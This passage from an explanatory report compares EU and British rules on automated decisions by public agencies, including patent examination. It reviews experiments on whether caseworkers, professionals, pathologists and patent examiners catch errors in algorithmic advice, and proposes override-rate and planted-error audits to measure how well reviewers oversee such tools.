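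For public agencies, EU and British rules differ mainly in who has to authorise the automation. In the EU, an agency usually needs legislation that permits automated decisions and sets the safeguards. A British agency can often rely on its existing legal functions and apply the safeguards itself. The British approach makes it easier to automate simple decisions, which may get people answers sooner. But most of the safeguards help only people who respond. In Michigan, about 44,000 people had not appealed fraud findings that the state later reversed, and a right to ask for human intervention would probably not have helped most of them.

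British law is clearer than the GDPR about token human approval. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same test. Organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act leaves much of the detail to guidance.

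The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published that guidance in draft on March 31, 2026 (ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026)). According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, employers must ensure that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The person's involvement must also be active and genuine, so authority alone may not be enough. For instance, officials using the Home Office's immigration tool could reject a recommendation but had to explain why in writing, which gave them a reason to accept it.

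The test is proving difficult to apply. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, cited evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the final guidance was expected later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. These rules give people rights in their own cases, whereas the British recording standard describes whole tools.

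### What a patent applicant would gain

Suppose the lure's inventor applies to Germany's national patent office, which has to follow both the GDPR and the AI Act. The GDPR does not bind the USPTO when it examines an American inventor's application, and the European Patent Office does not consider itself bound by the AI Act.

If she applies through a company, the company has no rights under Article 22, which protects only individuals. This is a serious gap, because companies file most patent applications. Patent law is more useful to companies. In the United States, for example, it gives them the same right as individuals to written reasons and an appeal.

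An individual applicant is in a slightly better position, but the GDPR's preamble describes the evaluation of "personal aspects", such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work, whereas deciding whether a lure is new means evaluating the lure. She could argue that an assessment of her invention also relates to her, but that would stretch a rule written for a different problem.

Patent examination is not a listed high-risk use under the AI Act either, and the list is exhaustive unless the Commission formally amends it. The closest entry in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the list, *Annex III*, covers tools that help judicial authorities research facts and law and apply the law to a case. Patent examiners do similar work, but in an administrative office. A tool for judges who hear patent appeals would fit that entry much better.

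Even if the EU added patents to its list, the list might not cover software like the USPTO's C* label. In the Commission's benefits example, a tool that only suggests who should assess a claim is outside the list. An applicant could argue that the C* label does more than that, because it also helps set the examiner's hours.

A ranked search result would probably not meet the SCHUFA test. Software produces the ranking automatically, and a refusal based on it has a legal effect. But the ranking compares documents instead of evaluating a person, and a document's first place on the list does not mean that refusal will follow in almost all cases. The examiner has to read the document and show that it discloses what the applicant claims. If examiners cited a top-ten document in 700 of 1,000 refusals, this would show that they find the list useful, not that it determined the outcome.

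A novelty score would be closer to the score in SCHUFA. If software rated each application from 0 to 100 and examiners refused nearly everything below 40, they would be drawing strongly on the score, whatever reasons they wrote afterwards. The inventor would still have to show that the score evaluated her as well as her lure.

Article 22 might apply more naturally to a missed fee. If a program wrongly records that the inventor didn't pay and closes her application, it has used information about her conduct to take away a legal right. The office could argue that the law itself ends an application when a fee is unpaid, or that legislation authorises the automation. But if Article 22 applies, she would have the right to ask a person to review her proof of payment.

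## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

A right to human review, or a rule that an official must approve each output, protects people only if the reviewer notices when the tool is wrong. Researchers have tested whether caseworkers, recruiters, bankers, police officers and doctors do. The findings vary widely, and even a fairly good reviewer can improve a tool's results less than one might expect.

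### How much a reviewer can improve the results

Suppose a tool labels 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. An official checks every label and corrects 30 of the errors, leaving 70. The official also mistakenly changes 2 percent of the 900 correct labels, which adds 18 new errors. The total is now 88, so 1,000 checks have lowered the error rate only from 10 percent to 8.8 percent. The general formula is:

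final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Here e is the tool's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns.

| Tool's error rate (e) | Errors corrected (c) | Correct outputs overturned (f) | Final error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 11.5% |
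| 2% | 30% | 2% | 3.4% |

In the third row, the official overturns so many correct labels that the agency would have done better without the check. In the last row, the official is as careful as in the first, but the tool makes so few errors that the official introduces more errors than they correct. An agency that buys a better tool and keeps the same review process can therefore end up with more errors than it would have without review.

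The formula counts all errors equally, which is not always right. An agency might reasonably accept a few more errors in total to avoid the worst ones, such as wrongly refusing treatment to a patient.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run between May and July 2025 with 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles. The caseworkers worked for nonprofit organisations that help people apply for food stamps, and had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules. A control group of 31 had no chatbot, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 percent.

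The caseworkers who worked alone got 49 percent of the questions right, and those with chatbot suggestions got 70 percent. With the best chatbots, which were right at least 96 percent of the time, caseworkers got 76 percent right, much less than if they had copied every answer.

To measure the effect of a wrong suggestion, the researchers looked at 35 questions on which some caseworkers had received one. These questions were harder than average:

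| Share of answers that were right | All 35 questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No suggestion | 38% | 75% | 22% |
| Correct suggestion | 73% | 85% | 68% |
| Wrong suggestion | 18.5% | 30% | 13% |

On these questions, c was 18.5 percent and f was about 27 percent. If a tool with a 10 percent error rate had advised the caseworkers, about 33 percent of their final answers would have been wrong. That is much higher than the tool's own 10 percent but far lower than the 62 percent they got wrong by themselves, so whether the combination is an improvement depends on what the agency would otherwise do.

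The results on the easy questions are the most worrying, although there were only four such questions. Most caseworkers answered them correctly when working alone, but many got them wrong after seeing an incorrect suggestion.

The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't change significantly with the chatbot's quality. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better. The median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, so people did not spend extra time checking.

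The test was harder than real work in one respect, because the researchers asked participants not to look anything up. A caseworker with the policy manual open might catch many more errors. Gosciak and colleagues suggest having chatbots quote the relevant rule word for word, but note that people need time and motivation to read it. More than a third of the participants failed an attention check.

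### Professionals and discriminatory recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a tool that discriminated. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained models on the results to predict how well a person would do.

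Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had performed well. About a third worked alone, and another third had recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had recommendations from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

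The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Those who worked without a model somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the discriminatory model led professionals to favour men and to discriminate against Italians.

Yet even when one candidate had a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that candidate only about 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model. The researchers therefore found algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. A tool can evidently shift the overall pattern of decisions even when people often disagree with it.

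Frequent disagreement with a tool doesn't show good oversight either. If a reviewer rejected 45 percent of a tool's recommendations at random, the share of wrong decisions would rise from 10 percent to 46 percent.

In the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that, but the professionals saw only six facts about each person, the same six that the generic model had used. A recruiter who has met the applicant, or an official with the full file, has evidence that the tool lacks.

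### Why earlier studies found less automation bias

Earlier experiments in the Netherlands suggest that independent evidence affects whether reviewers follow an algorithm. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. A later round with civil servants again found no automation bias, and no sign of the stereotyping. It took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

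Dutch police officers were similarly selective in *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock system for predicting crime. They followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Officers who do this can reject a bad recommendation that looks odd to them, but they may also reject a good one that would have corrected their own prejudice.

The Joint Research Centre's results partly confirm this, since the professionals in its study also overrode the fair model to suit their preferences. But the Los Angeles results show that wrong advice can do serious damage when people can check it only against their memory, whereas in the teacher experiments the contradicting evidence was on the same page as the advice.

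### What makes reviewers better or worse

**Expertise.** *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers for unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real job. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets at West Point followed wrong AI advice in an identification task about 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the general public. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so this is only weak evidence about expertise. The Los Angeles caseworkers were also professionals, but they covered a dozen or more programmes and knew none of them as well as a specialist would.

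Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that asking people to decide before they see a tool's answer reduces overreliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample before seeing the AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of an important threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments with AI, but 38 of those switches created a mistake and 29 corrected one, so the advice left them with nine more errors than before.

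The study reports automation bias in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate can't be compared directly with the caseworkers' results. The tool saves officials little time if they judge the case before seeing its output.

Time pressure did not make the pathologists switch wrongly more often, but their mistakes became larger. Patent research suggests that time matters even without AI. Work by Frakes and Wasserman, cited in *The Patent Lottery* (2026), found that promoted examiners have less time for each application and grant more patents, and that the additional patents are of below-average quality. Examiners' workloads have risen since then.

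The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. An agency can address the first problem cheaply by making it as easy to reject an output as to accept it.

A tool's explanation of its output can make people rely on the tool too much. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations help when checking the output is easier than doing the whole task. For example, an examiner can quickly check a quotation, but not whether an AI summary has left something out. Explanations made no difference to the Dutch police officers' trust. In another experiment, which its researchers described in *The Parliament Magazine*, people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations even after several rounds with an explanation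 of how the algorithm worked. The same article notes that child welfare experts did correct an algorithm's errors in practice.

The safety report also finds that automation bias varies with accountability, and the survey of earlier studies suggests that many online workers may have had no reason to check. An examiner who signs an office action and may have to defend it has more reason to check. That incentive weakens if managers count finished cases and nobody looks at the mistakes.

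### Patent examiners and machine searches

Search is harder to test than a label or a chatbot's answer because the worst mistake is leaving out a document, which the reviewer then never sees. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something the tool did not flag. An examiner reading a list from Similarity Search can easily discard a document about nappies, but has to search some other way to discover that the 1987 patent is missing. The value of c could therefore be close to zero for an examiner who stops at the list and much higher for one who also runs a good keyword search.

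*Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities* (Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal, 2020) studied this problem in patent examination, using an experiment and observational data. A machine learning tool can only work with the text it gets, and applicants may have strategic reasons to leave things out or word them unusually. The study found that the tool was biased towards documents with similar wording, and that users with expertise in the field could reduce this bias. For instance, someone who knows fishing tackle knows that older patents may call a lure a "plug" or an "artificial minnow" and will search for those words too.

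That is a good argument for keeping expert examiners, but the study came out two years before Similarity Search, so it can't show how well examiners make up for that tool's gaps. Britain's Intellectual Property Office also involved its examiners in early tests. *AI-assisted patent prior art searching* (2020), a feasibility study done for the office by Cardiff University, thanks eight of them for taking part in interviews, testing and evaluation. Eight examiners can help improve a prototype, but they are too few for a reliable estimate of how often examiners in general miss something.

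The USPTO does not appear to have published an experiment of this kind, but it now has plenty of data for one. In its October 2025 memo, the agency required examiners to use Similarity Search on every plant or utility application and told them to record their queries.

Compulsory use makes it harder to compare examiners who have the tool with those who don't. The office could instead vary when examiners see the machine's list. A randomly chosen half would see it straight away, and the other half only after finishing their own search. If the second group found more of the decisive documents, the office would know that seeing the list first was narrowing examiners' searches. It could then weigh that against any extra time that searching first took.

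### What an agency should measure and publish

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that they generally took one of three approaches: restricting fully automated decisions, leaving the final decision to an official's discretion, or requiring the official's involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all three assume people can oversee algorithms, that the evidence does not support this assumption, and that such policies can make a faulty tool look acceptable. He proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

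Later studies partly support his pessimism. The caseworkers and recruiters did badly, but the West Point cadets rejected most of the wrong advice. The difference makes his proposal more useful, because an agency can't tell from its job titles or rules which group its staff resemble.

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that officials reject or change. It is not enough by itself. Imagine three officials who each check the same 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and each override 48:

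| Official | Overrides that were right | Overrides that were wrong | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 48 | 0 | 52 |
| B | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| C | 3 | 45 | 142 |

All three have an override rate of 4.8 percent, but A halves errors and C adds 42. The agency can tell them apart by having an experienced colleague decide a sample of the overridden cases again, without knowing which answer came from the tool. The reviewer's net contribution is the number of right overrides minus the number of wrong ones.

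The accuracy of overrides still doesn't show how many errors officials accepted. The agency can have staff recheck a random sample of accepted outputs, but if the tool is rarely wrong, it will need a large sample to find many errors. A quicker method is to take old cases with known answers, insert mistakes like those the tool makes, and mix them into officials' ordinary work. A patent office could use an application whose AI summary omits the definition of "transmitter", or a draft rejection that cites an irrelevant passage. The agency also needs test cases with correct outputs, because otherwise officials could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It can then estimate c from the faulty outputs and f from the correct ones.

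With 100 planted errors, a catch rate of 30 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish poor reviewing from good. The agency must remove the test cases before they affect anyone, and should keep them rare, because officials who expect planted errors may be more careful than usual.

Planted cases also remove much of the legal difficulty of proving automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the bias is hard to prove when people disagree about what the unbiased decision would have been, as they may over fairness in hiring, and that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. Whether a summary left out a definition is a question of fact. Where the answer is often a matter of judgment, such as whether an invention is obvious, the agency should use cases on which several experts have independently agreed.

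The time officials spend on each case helps explain the other results. If they catch few planted errors and approve most outputs within seconds, the agency has a good reason to give them more time or fewer cases. Quick approvals alone are not enough reason, because the cases may have been easy.

An agency can test whether a tool improves decisions overall by running a trial on live cases. *Better Together?* (2025) reports such a trial in child protection. Researchers randomly assigned households to two groups and let social workers see an algorithm's risk scores for only one group. The workers otherwise followed nearly the same procedure, so the researchers could compare their decisions and what later happened to the children. Michigan had no such comparison for its unemployment cases, so its review couldn't show how much staff involvement had helped.

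For each tool used in people's cases, an agency could publish a short table every year with:

- the tool's error rate, from a sample that staff decided without seeing its output
- the override rate and the share of overrides that were right
- the share of planted errors that officials caught, and the share of correct test outputs that they overturned
- the median time per case, with and without the tool
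- the tool's version, the test dates, the number of cases and the type of staff

Figures for whole teams are enough, and publishing them for individuals would encourage officials to protect their scores, perhaps by avoiding difficult cases. The agency should keep the planted cases private so that it can reuse them. In fraud detection, it may have to publish only overall rates.
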